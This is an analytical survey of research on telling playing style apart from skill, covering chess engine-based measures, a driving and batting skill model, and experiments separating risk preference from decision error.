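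Comparisons among players of similar strength give better evidence of individuality. Frisoni and colleagues' copies of grandmasters and McIlroy-Young and colleagues' 30.8% identification rate for top players are both evidence against the strongest claim, that elite players have become interchangeable. However, Frisoni and colleagues could not reliably tell their ten grandmasters apart with more conventional identification methods.

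### Where individuality shows

For players rated above 2,500, the gain was 1.35% in the opening (moves 2 to 5, since Carlson left out each side's first move) and about 0.2% after that.

But there are far more later moves. In a 40-move game, four moves at 1.35% add up to 5.4, while 35 moves at 0.2% add up to 7. If the model's errors are about the same size throughout the game, around half the total gain comes after the first five moves. Individuality is therefore much easier to see in the opening, but it is also present later in the game.

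The personal vector improved predictions by 0.76% for castling and 0.64% for quiet pawn moves, compared with 0.18% for checks and 0.14% for moving a rook to an open file. Castling and quiet pawn moves are common early in the game, so their larger gains may largely be the opening effect again. The vector made predictions 0.88% worse when a player gave checkmate, since taking an immediate win has little to do with taste.

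The gain also disappeared under time pressure. The personal vectors did 0.6% better than the generic one when players had more than a minute left, but 0.3% worse when they had less than ten seconds. Players usually run short of time late in the game, where the gain is small anyway, so time pressure may not be the only cause. But the loss suggests that hurried players also depart from their usual habits.

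This result fits poorly with the idea that taste adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If hurrying lowers precision, quality has less influence on the choice of move, so a fixed taste should become more visible. The result fits better with a taste whose effect shrinks as precision falls, which is what happens when taste is measured by how many pawns a player would give up for a preferred move.

### Does a memorised repertoire count as style?

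A lasting preference between equally good openings counts as style, and many players seem to agree. In Frisoni and colleagues' survey, 60% of respondents said opening repertoire helps make a player recognisable. More chose an attacking or defensive inclination (88%) or attitude to risk (68%). Only 36% chose preferences between equally good moves, although these are the preferences that should still distinguish players if play becomes perfect.

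A repertoire can also reflect these broader tendencies. Someone who enjoys attacking may choose openings that lead to open positions. Players make such choices at home, with a computer and plenty of time, so they may express their taste more deliberately in a repertoire than in a move at the board.

The main objection is that a repertoire contains fewer decisions than it appears to. A player who decides once to answer the king's pawn with the Sicilian Defence, and then does so in 1,000 games, gives a model 1,000 examples of a single choice. In MATILDA's test data, Carlson found that 34.6% of test moves in the first five moves of the game repeated a move the same player had made in the same position in an earlier game. After the tenth move, the figure was 0.7%.

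Removing the repeats barely changed MATILDA's advantage over Maia-3 at the highest ratings. However, most of that advantage comes from Stockfish's evaluations, so this check does not show how much of the personal vectors' gain comes from repetition. Reporting the gain from repeated openings separately would help, even if repertoire counts as style.

Elite players' opening repertoires are also broad and partly shared. When Frisoni and colleagues sorted games into 3,627 opening variations, a grandmaster's most common variation with either colour usually made up only 2 to 5% of the games. After 15 moves by each side, 3.5% of the move sequences still appeared in more than one game. About 60% of these repeats came from the same player using a sequence again, while different players shared the other 40%, which Frisoni and colleagues attribute to common theory and preparation with engines.

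### Measuring style near the optimum

Whether style seems to fade among the strongest players also depends on how researchers measure it. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2024) develops a general measure called playstyle similarity, which compares two sets of recorded play, each made up of game screens and the actions taken in response.

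A neural network first sorts the screens into states, so that similar situations count as the same. For each state s that occurs in both sets, the method calculates a distance, d(s), between the two players' action frequencies. The similarity is then

(sum of e^(−d(s)) over the shared states) / (number of states in either set)

A shared state adds 1 if the players act identically and less if they differ, while a state that only one player reached adds nothing. Suppose two players visit ten states between them and share four, with distances of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The shared states add 1 + 1 + 0.37 + 0.37, or 2.74, and dividing by the ten states gives a similarity of 0.27.

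The method works with little data. In two racing games and seven Atari games, it matched play to the right player or program more than 90% of the time from 512 pairs of screens and actions, less than half an episode. But the formula has no term for quality of play, so a difference in skill counts as a difference in style.

A test in the racing game TORCS illustrates this. Lin and colleagues used 25 versions of a computer driver, one for each combination of five target speeds and five levels of random noise in its actions, and treated each version as a separate style. Two samples from the driver with the lowest speed and least noise had a similarity of 0.075. Raising the target speed from 60 to 80 reduced the similarity to 0.047, while keeping the speed at 60 and adding the most noise reduced it to 0.042. Noise makes a driver less precise without changing its aim, so in this comparison losing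 precision changed the measured style more than the largest change in aim did.

In chess, the same formula would tend to make players look more alike as they improved. Where one move is clearly best, two strong players will both choose it, so the distance between them approaches zero whatever their tastes. If similarity rose with rating, that would therefore show that players increasingly agree on good moves, but their preferences between equally good moves might still differ as much as before.

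One step in the calculation could hide even that rise. Before applying the formula, Lin and colleagues divide each distance by the average distance in the comparison. Suppose the average is 0.6 among amateurs and 0.1 among grandmasters. If a researcher divides each group's distances by that group's own average, both averages become 1, and the grandmasters appear to differ from one another as much as the amateurs do. Comparing the two levels requires using the same divisor for both.

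The measure is also sensitive to openings. Players with different repertoires reach few of the same positions, so they would score as dissimilar even if they would play identically from any given position. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that chance and other players' decisions can also reduce the overlap, and in chess the opponent makes half the moves.

Turk and Polson offer a proof that playing style is mathematically identifiable, which sounds more decisive. They treat a game as a path whose coordinates are the stage of the game and their measurements of complexity, move quality and engine matches. They then calculate the path's signature, an infinite list of numbers that records how the coordinates change and in what order.

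The first entries of a path's signature give the overall change in each coordinate, and later ones add information about the order in which the coordinates change. For example, a path that goes two units right and then three units up has the same first entries as a straight line between the same endpoints. Later entries distinguish the two by the signed area between the path and the line, which is 3 for the path with a corner and 0 for the straight one.

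Existing theorems show that a signature determines its path, except for the speed of travel and any backtracking that cancels out. Under technical conditions, the average signature also determines the probability distribution that the paths came from. So if two players' games follow different distributions, their average signatures differ, and an observer with enough games can tell the players apart. The bound on the estimation error halves when the number of games quadruples.

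The proof assumes that the players' distributions differ, so it cannot show whether two elite players differ or why. Turk and Polson define style as the whole distribution of a player's games, so a difference in skill counts as a difference in style. The number of engine matches, a common indicator of strength, is among the first entries of the signature. Including skill makes sense for their main application, catching cheats, because engine help can make a player more accurate just when positions become difficult. In practice they keep only 21 entries, and the guarantee for the infinite list does not extend to a list that short.

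Suppose two players never make a move that loses any value, but one always picks the sharpest of the equally good moves and the other picks the quietest. Their records for quality would be identical, but their signatures could still differ because they would reach positions of different complexity. They might also match the engine's first choice at different rates, but that difference would depend only on which of the tied moves the engine happened to list first.

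## Can skill be measured without mistaking style for it?

Measures of skill can correct for much of the effect of style, but none removes it completely. A common measure in chess is average loss, which is how many pawns worse a player's moves are, on average, than the engine's best move. Players who prefer quiet positions tend to do well on it, partly because those positions offer fewer chances to make a serious mistake.

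### Equal players, unequal losses

Suppose two players each make a mistake on 10% of their moves. One prefers quiet positions, where a mistake loses half a pawn on average, and the other prefers sharp positions, where it loses a whole pawn. The quiet player's average loss is 0.05 pawns per move and the sharp player's is 0.10, so the sharp player looks half as good.

The sharp player may have a good reason to play this way, because the opponent's mistakes also lose twice as much. Against someone who goes wrong on 15% of moves, the quiet player gains a net 0.025 pawns per turn and the sharp player gains 0.05, which over 30 turns comes to 0.75 and 1.5 pawns. The sharp player's preference doubles their average loss, but also their advantage over weaker opponents and their disadvantage against stronger ones.

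Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta raise the same concern in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*. They expect a quiet player who avoids tactics to have a lower average loss than a tactician who wins by steering games into difficult positions.

### Ranking the world champions

In a well-known 2006 test of average loss, *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Guid and Bratko used the measure to compare 14 world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Kramnik. They used the engine Crafty, searching 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side), to analyse more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches. They started at move 12 to leave out most opening preparation. They also left out moves made when one side was more than two pawns ahead, since a winning player may sensibly prefer a safe move to the best one.

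José Raúl Capablanca, the third champion, had the lowest average loss. But he was famous for clear, simple play, and Guid and Bratko had expected the measure to favour such players. So they designed a way to estimate how complex each position was.

Crafty searched each position to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Whenever a deeper search changed its preferred move, Guid and Bratko increased the position's complexity score by the gap in value between the new best move and the second-best. Two changes, with gaps of 0.3 and 0.2 pawns, gave a complexity of 0.5. A switch between two nearly equal moves added almost nothing, because a player could safely choose either. The champions' average loss rose with complexity, which suggests the measure captures at least part of what makes a position hard.

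Guid and Bratko then sorted the positions into bands of complexity and calculated each champion's average loss in each band. To estimate how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, they weighted each band by how often it occurred in all the champions' games combined.

The same correction works on the two players in the earlier example. Suppose 80% of the quiet player's positions are quiet and 80% of the sharp player's are sharp. Their average losses are 0.06 and 0.09. If we weight both kinds of position equally, each player's average loss is 0.075.

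| Champion | Average complexity | Average loss | Loss in equally complex positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.275 | 0.101 | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.323 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.309 | 0.128 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.319 | 0.129 | 0.130 |
| Tal | 0.403 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Steinitz | 0.410 | 0.230 | 0.222 |

The correction put Kramnik first and Capablanca second. It also removed about a quarter of the gap between Capablanca and Mikhail Tal, a champion known for wild attacks, but Tal stayed in 11th place. The rest of the gap could be a difference in skill, or the complexity measure could be missing some of what made Tal's positions hard. The measure is based on changes in a computer's choice of move, and Guid and Bratko suggest a psychological study of how well it matches what people find difficult.

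Even with a perfect measure of complexity, the ranking would depend on the mix of positions used to compare players. Karpov comes out slightly ahead of Kasparov on the average mix, but Guid and Bratko calculate that Kasparov would do better if both had played Tal's mix. Someone has to choose the mix, and players with different strengths will do better on different ones.

### Can a weaker engine judge a champion?

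Crafty was probably weaker than some of the champions it assessed. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) objected that the method only identifies who played most like Crafty. He gave the example of a bishop move with which Kasparov crushed Nigel Short in 2001. At 12 plies, Crafty rated the move more than two pawns worse than its own choice and did not include it among its 20 best moves.

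Guid and Bratko answered with a calculation, which the chess site ChessBase published alongside Riis's review. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability q, and each position has n inferior moves that are equally likely as mistakes. The engine agrees with the player either when both find the best move or when both make the same mistake, so the rate of agreement is

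p × q + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n

With q = 0.7 and n = 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are too low, but they are in the right order. The third player gets no advantage from being exactly as good as the engine.

The calculation assumes that the engine's mistakes are unrelated to the player's, and style can break this assumption. Suppose two players both find the best move 90% of the time, but one plays quiet positions, where the engine finds it 80% of the time, and the other plays sharp positions, where the engine finds it only 60% of the time. By the same formula, the quiet player scores 72.2% and the sharp player 54.4%, and analysing more games would not close this gap.

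Guid and Bratko later repeated the analysis in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, with different search depths and the stronger engines Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. Capablanca still did best and Steinitz worst. But Rybka 3 put Kasparov ahead of Karpov, reversing Crafty's order, and rated Bobby Fischer much more highly than Crafty had. Guid and Bratko conclude that an engine's style may affect the rankings, but only to a limited extent.

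These results mostly answer the complaint that Crafty was too weak, but not the one about simple positions, because a player who avoids complications will have fewer chances to make serious mistakes whichever engine is used. Guid and Bratko describe the problem of allowing for difficulty as "still not completely resolved".

Riis also made an objection that would apply even to a perfect engine. When several moves all keep a draw, the best is the one most likely to provoke a mistake, and that depends on the opponent. A ChessBase reader, Pavel Dimnik, added that great players are good at getting the kind of position they want. If this ability is part of skill, correcting for complexity removes some skill along with the style. Ratings reward the ability because they count results, but for the same reason they also partly reflect style.

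### Intrinsic ratings

Average loss uses only the values of the move played and the best move. Regan and Haworth use the values of all the reasonable moves, so that their model can tell an easy choice from a hard one. If p₀ is the probability that a player chooses the best move, the probability of choosing move i is

pᵢ = p₀^a, where a = e^((δᵢ/s)^c)

Here δᵢ is how much worse move i is than the best move, on the logarithmic scale that allows for the size of the advantage. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines p₀. The parameter s, called sensitivity, falls as precision rises. The parameter c is called consistency, and a higher c makes large mistakes rarer.

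Suppose a position is even and has only two legal moves, one worse than the other by 0.2 pawns. With the values of s and c that fit players rated 2,700, the model gives the worse move a probability of 26%. With the values for players rated 1,600, the probability is 33%. If the difference is two pawns, the probabilities are 6% and 17%.

To turn s and c into a rating, Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, tests every player on the same positions. The program first fits s and c to the player's own games. It then uses them to predict the average loss, on the logarithmic scale, that the player would have had in a fixed set of positions from the world championships of 2005 to 2007. A straight-line formula converts this prediction into a rating:

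intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15413 × predicted average loss

A predicted loss of 0.06 gives a rating of about 2,646. The rating depends on predictions for the same test for everyone, so playing only simple positions does not directly raise a player's rating.

An example from Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta shows how much the available moves can affect how often a player matches an engine. Karpov shared first place with Tal at a 1979 tournament in Montreal, yet he matched Rybka's first choice on only 49.9% of moves, the lowest rate of the ten players. The average in recent world championship games was 57.5%. But because the choices in Karpov's positions were less clear-cut, the model predicted that a player of world championship standard would have matched only 51.1% there. Karpov therefore played about as well as the model predicted for a player of that standard.

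The method also gives a different result for Capablanca. A ChessBase reader had asked how he could lead a ranking based on championship matches after losing the 1927 match to Alexander Alekhine. Regan's intrinsic ratings for that match are 2,812 for Alekhine and 2,730 for Capablanca, though the margins of error overlap.

### Do sensitivity and consistency separate ability from taste?

Both parameters, s and c, describe how a player responds to losses in engine value, so neither measures taste separately from ability. According to the blog post *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017), s matters most for small differences in value, while c governs how often a player makes large mistakes. Improving either makes inferior moves less likely.

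*Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (Regan, 2024) links s to strategic judgement, as in Karpov, and c to consistency in "tactical minefields", as in Tal. This is a contrast between two skills, though it sounds like one between styles. A player could be superb in tactical positions and still dislike them.

The two parameters also hardly varied independently in Regan and Haworth's data. While s roughly doubled between the strongest and weakest groups, c stayed between 0.430 and 0.545 and tended to rise with rating. They then replaced c with a straight-line function of rating and fitted s alone. They pooled the games of all players at each rating, so their results cannot show how much c differs between players of equal strength. Regan later found the trade-off between the two parameters "difficult to assess", which is one reason for using the common test positions.

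The formula has no term for taste, so it counts taste as a lack of skill. Suppose a player knows exactly what every move is worth but will give up 0.2 pawns for an attack. The model can fit those moves only by raising s or lowering c, and either change lowers the intrinsic rating. A model of style that omits quality has the reverse error, since it counts differences in skill as differences in style.

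The common test also assumes that a player's s and c would be the same in other positions. If a player is excellent in quiet positions and poor in sharp ones, values fitted to their quiet games would predict too small a loss on a sharper test. Regan's current model adds a third parameter that uses the moves' values at shallower search depths. This helps it represent moves that look good at first and turn out badly, but it still doesn't represent a player's preference for one kind of move over another.

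### How much depends on the position

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have worked out the result of every move in these positions under perfect play, so the study didn't have to rely on fallible engines. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million positions from three-minute online games, mostly between amateurs, and 880,000 from international tournaments.

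"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection" counts the legal moves in each chess position and how many of them are blunders. It then compares how well the position's difficulty, the player's rating and the time left on the clock predict blunders. Difficulty was a significantly better predictor than either rating or time. Even the share of legal moves that were blunders could be more informative than the player's skill.

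This makes it very risky to compare raw error rates. Suppose a weak player blunders twice as often as a strong one in any given position, but hard positions produce five times as many blunders as easy ones. If the strong player meets only hard positions and the weak player only easy ones, the strong player will blunder two and a half times as often.

The finding does not mean that skill matters little. How well a factor predicts errors depends on how much it varies in the data, and these positions ranged from one blunder among many safe moves to one safe move among many blunders. Endgames with six pieces may also differ from the rest of the game. And as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, even a measure based on perfect knowledge of the result gives no credit for setting the opponent problems.

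Another way to allow for difficulty is to compare the human with an engine of similar strength in the same position. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior*, made this comparison for more than 100,000 moves by players rated at least 2,500. They limited one version of Stockfish to a search depth of 12, which they estimate gives it a rating of about 2,700. A much stronger version then scored both the human's move and the restricted engine's. If the human's move loses 0.3 pawns and the restricted engine's loses 0.2, the human has done 0.1 pawns worse.

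Zegners and colleagues compared moves by the same player within the same game, so differences between players could not explain the results. Compared with their play in balanced positions, players were 7.9 percentage points more likely to do worse than the restricted engine when they were more than half a pawn ahead. When they were more than half a pawn behind, they were 3.1 points more likely to do better than the engine and 2.5 points less likely to do worse.

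One explanation from Zegners and colleagues is that players who are ahead choose safer or simpler moves. Average loss counts this caution as error, and the caution begins well before the two-pawn limit beyond which Guid and Bratko discarded moves. Another explanation is that players who are ahead concentrate less, which would be a real decline in performance, and the moves alone don't show which explanation is right.

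The comparison works only if the positions that are hard for the restricted engine are also hard for humans. Zegners and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test their central assumption, and in the work that led to Maia, weakened versions of Stockfish did not resemble weaker humans. The revised version of their paper, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), describes the restricted engine as a benchmark for a player with limited powers of calculation, where the earlier version called it fully rational. The new description is more accurate because players can improve on the engine's choice. Their faster decisions differed from it more often but were better on average, possibly because of intuition and experience.

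### Blending a novice with an expert

Driving and batting have no equivalent of a chess engine that can evaluate every possible action. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, August 2026) presents SAIL, a method that instead measures skill by comparing people with examples of novices and experts.

SAIL learns one vector per person from all of that person's laps or swings, so that a single bad attempt has little influence. It uses the vector to predict what the person will do, but the prediction has to be a blend:

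predicted behaviour = α × expert behaviour + (1 − α) × novice behaviour

The share α runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between moments and between aspects of behaviour, such as speed and steering. If the expert takes a bend at 120 km/h and novices take it at 80 km/h, the predicted speed for an α of 0.75 is 110 km/h. Schrum and colleagues reason that the vector is less likely to encode a person's driving style if it only has to place them between novice and expert.

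They also divide the vector into parts, one for each subskill. Racing has six, including vehicle handling, gaze control and knowledge of technique. Separate tests score each subskill, using measures such as the sideways force a driver reaches in a skidding drill or the result of a written exam. In some training steps, the program replaces one part of a driver's vector, such as vehicle handling, with the same part from another driver. The predicted driving must then change so that a second network can infer the other driver's score for that subskill from it.

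The racing data consist of 1,545 laps driven in a simulator by 95 people, from novices to experts. Schrum and colleagues compared SAIL with four established methods for learning vectors from behaviour. They also tested SAIL without the swaps, and without either the swaps or the blending.

| Racing result | SAIL | Without swaps | Without swaps or blending | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
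| Prediction error on familiar tracks | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.05 | 4.15 |
| Prediction error on a new track | 6.37 | 6.50 | 12.77 | 10.27 |
| Match between each part and its subskill (higher is better) | 3.25 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 2.40 |

Blending nearly halved the prediction error, while the swaps mainly made each part of the vector correspond to its subskill. The results on new tracks are less certain because they varied widely between test runs.

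Schrum and colleagues had baseball data from only 13 players and 74 swings, and they added artificial players made by altering the recordings. SAIL again had the clearest correspondence between parts and subskills, but it was only slightly ahead of the next-best method (0.758 against 0.724). Its prediction error was slightly higher than the version without swaps.

A driver's style also helps to predict what they will do, so accurate predictions do not show that the vector contains only skill. SAIL also computed almost identical vectors from different laps by the same driver, but style can be just as stable. Better evidence comes from a professional coach's ranking of 22 drivers who were not in SAIL's training data. The ranking agreed closely with SAIL's overall skill estimates, with a correlation of 0.81. Another model also predicted what instructors would say to a driver more accurately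 with SAIL's vectors than with lap times, so the vectors contain more than overall speed.

### What if there is only one expert?

In these experiments, the expert behaviour for racing came from the single best-performing driver, and for baseball from one player chosen with a coach's help. This is a problem if experts have more than one good way of acting.

Suppose the reference expert passes one metre from the inside of a bend and novices pass five metres from it. A second expert, who is just as fast, passes at three metres. An equal blend of novice and reference expert fits this driver best. If this held throughout the lap, SAIL would estimate that the second expert was only halfway between novice and expert.

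A third expert might pass at half a metre. No blend can produce that distance, because every blend lies between the novice and expert values. The closest match is the reference expert, so this driver would get the highest skill estimate, and the difference in style would not show. With blending, style therefore has no effect on the skill estimate in some cases and lowers it in others.

The subskill tests offer some protection during training. The second expert would do well in the skidding drill and written exam, which would push their vector towards a higher estimate. But when SAIL assesses a new person, it fits their vector only to their recorded behaviour, without using test scores. The coach's ranking does not rule out the problem either, because people ranging from novice to expert probably differ mostly in skill. Comparing drivers with equal lap times would be a better test, because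 their skill estimates should not depend on how closely they follow the reference expert's line.

Schrum and colleagues' formula allows for several experts, each with a separate weight. The weights could describe which expert someone resembles, and α could describe how skilled they are. This would come close to separating style from skill, but the examples would have to cover the main good ways of driving. Blending the experts' driving would also need care, because the average of two fast lines through a bend may be slow.

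## When people choose between gambles, do we see taste or ability?

Choices between gambles reflect both taste and ability. A common way of measuring risk preference can make people who often make mistakes look cautious or bold, depending on which gambles the experimenter offers. Economists usually lack an outside check on ability like the game results and engine evaluations that chess researchers use, because turning down a gamble is a mistake only if taking it would have been better by the person's own standards.

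### Measuring risk aversion with a list

People are risk-averse if they accept a lower average payment in return for less uncertainty. Experimenters often measure this with a choice list, a table in which each row has a safer and a riskier option, and the riskier one improves down the table. In a list used in Denmark, the safer option was always a coin toss for 30 or 50 kroner, which averages 40. The riskier option was a coin toss for 5 kroner or a larger prize, which rose from 60 in the first row to 220 in the tenth.

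The riskier option averages 37.5 kroner in the second row and 42.5 in the third. Someone who cares only about the average therefore chooses the safer option twice and the riskier one eight times. A more risk-averse person switches later, so the number of safe choices measures risk aversion. At the end, the experimenter picks one row at random and pays out the participant's choice in that row, so participants have a reason to take every row seriously.

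In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010) found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse and more impatient in a representative sample of about 1,000 German adults. The study used real payments and two cognitive tests, and the relationships remained after controlling for personal characteristics. The obvious interpretation is that ability and taste are correlated.

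### How errors look like caution

Suppose a person's taste implies n safe choices on a ten-row list, but they answer a share e of the rows at random. Half of their random answers will be safe, so on average they make

(1 − e) × n + e × 5

safe choices. Someone whose taste implies two safe choices, and who answers at random 40% of the time, makes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5, or 3.2. They look more cautious than they are, because eight of the ten rows give them a chance to err towards safety and only two give them a chance to err towards risk.

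On a list where the same taste implies eight safe choices, the average number of safe choices is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5, or 6.8, so the person looks less risk-averse than they are. If people with low test scores make more errors, they will seem more risk-averse than others on one list and less so on the other, even if everybody has the same taste.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues built an experiment on this logic in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (2016). In the 2013 working paper, they argue that Dohmen and colleagues and two other teams with similar findings used lists on which errors exaggerate risk aversion. One of the other two teams, which studied trainee truckers, also used a list with the opposite bias, and on that list low scorers took more risk. But that list involved losses, which people may treat differently for other reasons.

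### One population, two lists

Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults to take part over the internet, and about 11% did. In May 2008, 2,334 people completed the list described above. They also had ten minutes to solve 20 puzzles by completing patterns of symbols. In June 2009, 1,396 of them completed a second list, on which someone who cares only about the average payment makes five safe choices instead of two. Andersson and colleagues left out anyone who had chosen the same side in every row, which left 1,756 people for the first list and 1,142 for the second.

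Their sample was mildly risk-averse. They described each person's taste with a standard formula in which the value of x kroner is

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

A γ (gamma) of 0 means that only the average payment matters, and a higher γ means more risk aversion. The average estimate was 0.25. Someone with that γ who never erred would make three safe choices on the first list and six on the second. Errors should therefore raise the number of safe choices on the first list and lower it on the second.

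The results followed this pattern. Higher scorers made fewer safe choices on the first list (correlation −0.07) and more on the second (0.11). Among the 905 people in both analyses, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.08, so a change in who took part does not explain the reversal.

| Number of safe choices | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Answering entirely at random | 5 | 5 |
| No errors, average taste (γ = 0.25) | 3 | 6 |
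| Fitted average for a test score of 0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Fitted average for a test score of 20 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

The last two rows show the values at the ends of the straight lines that Andersson and colleagues fitted to the data. At the lowest scores, both lines are close to five safe choices, the number that guessing would produce. As scores rise, the lines move apart towards the numbers that the average taste implies.

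Test scores explained only about 1% of the variation in safe choices on either list, so the lists mostly measured other differences between people. But Dohmen and colleagues also reported a correlation, and a correlation whose sign depends on the list is poor evidence that ability and taste are linked.

Andersson and colleagues then combined the lists and estimated taste and noise together. Their model resembles the softmax, with a noise parameter that rises as choice precision falls. When they gave everybody the same noise, γ was estimated to be 0.008 lower for each extra puzzle solved. When they let noise depend on the test score, this difference halved to 0.004 and was no longer statistically significant, while noise fell clearly as scores rose. The standard error was 0.004, so a weak link between ability and taste remains possible. The reversal between the lists is stronger evidence than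 this null result.

Allowing for noise can also reveal a difference in taste. Older participants made noisier choices, and age seemed unrelated to risk aversion until the model accounted for this. It then estimated that older people were slightly less risk-averse. Estimates for personality traits such as agreeableness hardly changed, which suggests that the lists measure some taste as well as error.

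The distinction matters for policy. People with low test scores are less likely to own shares. If this is because they dislike risk, Andersson and colleagues reason, there is little case for encouraging them to invest. But if they avoid shares by mistake, simpler products or financial education could make them better off.

### Taking the risk out of the gamble

Andersson and colleagues treated errors as noise around a real taste for risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked whether some well-known risk preferences might be mostly error.

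Many experiments have found that people value a small chance of a gain at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less. They might pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25, but less than $22.50 for a 90% chance. The pattern reverses for losses, and economists call the combination the fourfold pattern. People also tend to show loss aversion, refusing a coin flip that could lose them $10 unless they could win considerably more. Both findings are central to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

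Oprea described each gamble as 100 boxes. For the 90% chance of $25, 90 boxes held $25 and ten held nothing, and the participant would receive the contents of one box opened at random. Each gamble had a riskless "mirror" with the same boxes, but the participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this case is $22.50. Taste for risk cannot affect the value of a mirror, so any valuation other than that amount is a mistake.

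In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued gambles and mirrors using choice lists. They made much the same mistakes with mirrors as they seemed to make with gambles. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one also tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk, people should show them in gambles but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did.

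Simplifying the arithmetic by using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea suggests that participants could do the sums but avoided the effort of working out what the task required, and relied on rough shortcuts instead. A group of 113 students, playing for five times as much money, showed a weaker fourfold pattern in both tasks. Their choices also differed more between the tasks. In mirrors, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong as in gambles, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. So the size of the effect depends on who takes part and how much money is at stake.

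Oprea concludes that valuations of gambles are an unreliable guide to people's tastes, but doesn't claim that those tastes don't exist.

### Did participants know that the mirrors were riskless?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and gambles as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance.

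Confusion can produce the fourfold pattern in two ways. Some participants may have thought the mirrors were gambles. Others may have answered carelessly, which has the same effect as on the Danish lists. If random valuations average $12.50, the middle of the range, someone who answers at random 40% of the time will value the 10% gamble at $6.50 on average and the 90% gamble at $18.50, and so will seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Someone who answers both tasks this way will show the pattern in both, which would help explain the correlation.

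In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea objects that the reanalysis depends on using medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the median valuation of a mirror was about right, but the mean still deviated from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory. About three-quarters of the deviations went that way, and valuations of gambles and mirrors were still correlated.

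The mean and the median can disagree like this when a minority answers carelessly. If 60% of people value the 10% mirror correctly and 40% guess, the median is correct but the mean is not. The three-quarters figure doesn't rule out guessing either, because random answers would mostly fall on the side that prospect theory predicts. Of all the amounts between $0 and $25, 90% are too high for a 10% mirror and 75% for a 25% mirror.

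Oprea accepts much of this, and replies to the blog that mirrors were meant to measure exactly this kind of careless or approximate answer. Oprea also says that the comprehension questions were there to train people, who had to correct each error before continuing, and that the error rate fell from question to question. In this view, someone who made errors probably put in little effort but had understood the rules by the time the experiment began.

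Both sides therefore agree that the valuations contain a lot of error, but they disagree about whether earlier experiments on gambles contained as much. The rate of incoherent answers suggests that they contained less, so the mirrors probably overstate the error in the older findings.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the patterns can appear without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky themselves called the patterns normatively unacceptable and traced them to general features of perception. Wakker argues that much of the dispute comes from the word "preference". Economists usually use it to mean whatever people choose, including mistakes, whereas Oprea uses it to mean what people would choose if they judged correctly. Oprea's sense is closer to taste because it leaves out the effects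 of limited competence.

### New experiments with clearer instructions

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested the confusion explanation in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between two options instead of naming a value. Some tasks were gambles, and others looked like gambles but carried no risk. In the riskless tasks, someone who always took the larger payment would choose the option resembling the safe gamble half the time. A share above half means that people are treating a guaranteed payment as if it were risky.

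| Share choosing the safe or safe-looking option | Gambles | Riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants described the options after choosing | 76% | 64% |
| Participants described the options before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Tasks modelled on Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |

When participants had to think about the options first, or received a reminder, the false caution mostly disappeared from the riskless tasks, but risk aversion in the gambles hardly changed. Participants who described the options before choosing showed confusion in 12% of the riskless tasks, where they wrote down a payment that depended on chance. They chose the safe-looking option in 71% of those cases, compared with 53% of the other riskless tasks.

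After the reminder, participants still took the smaller payment in 27% of the riskless tasks, but these mistakes went almost equally in both directions. So difficulty alone did not make people look risk-averse.

The experiments also count against Oprea's view that comprehension errors only identify people who put in little effort. If careless shortcuts caused risk aversion, the careful participants should have shown less of it. In the tasks modelled on Oprea's, participants who made no comprehension errors chose the safe gamble 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. Comprehension errors in the main experiment also predicted later misunderstandings, even though participants had seen the right answers.

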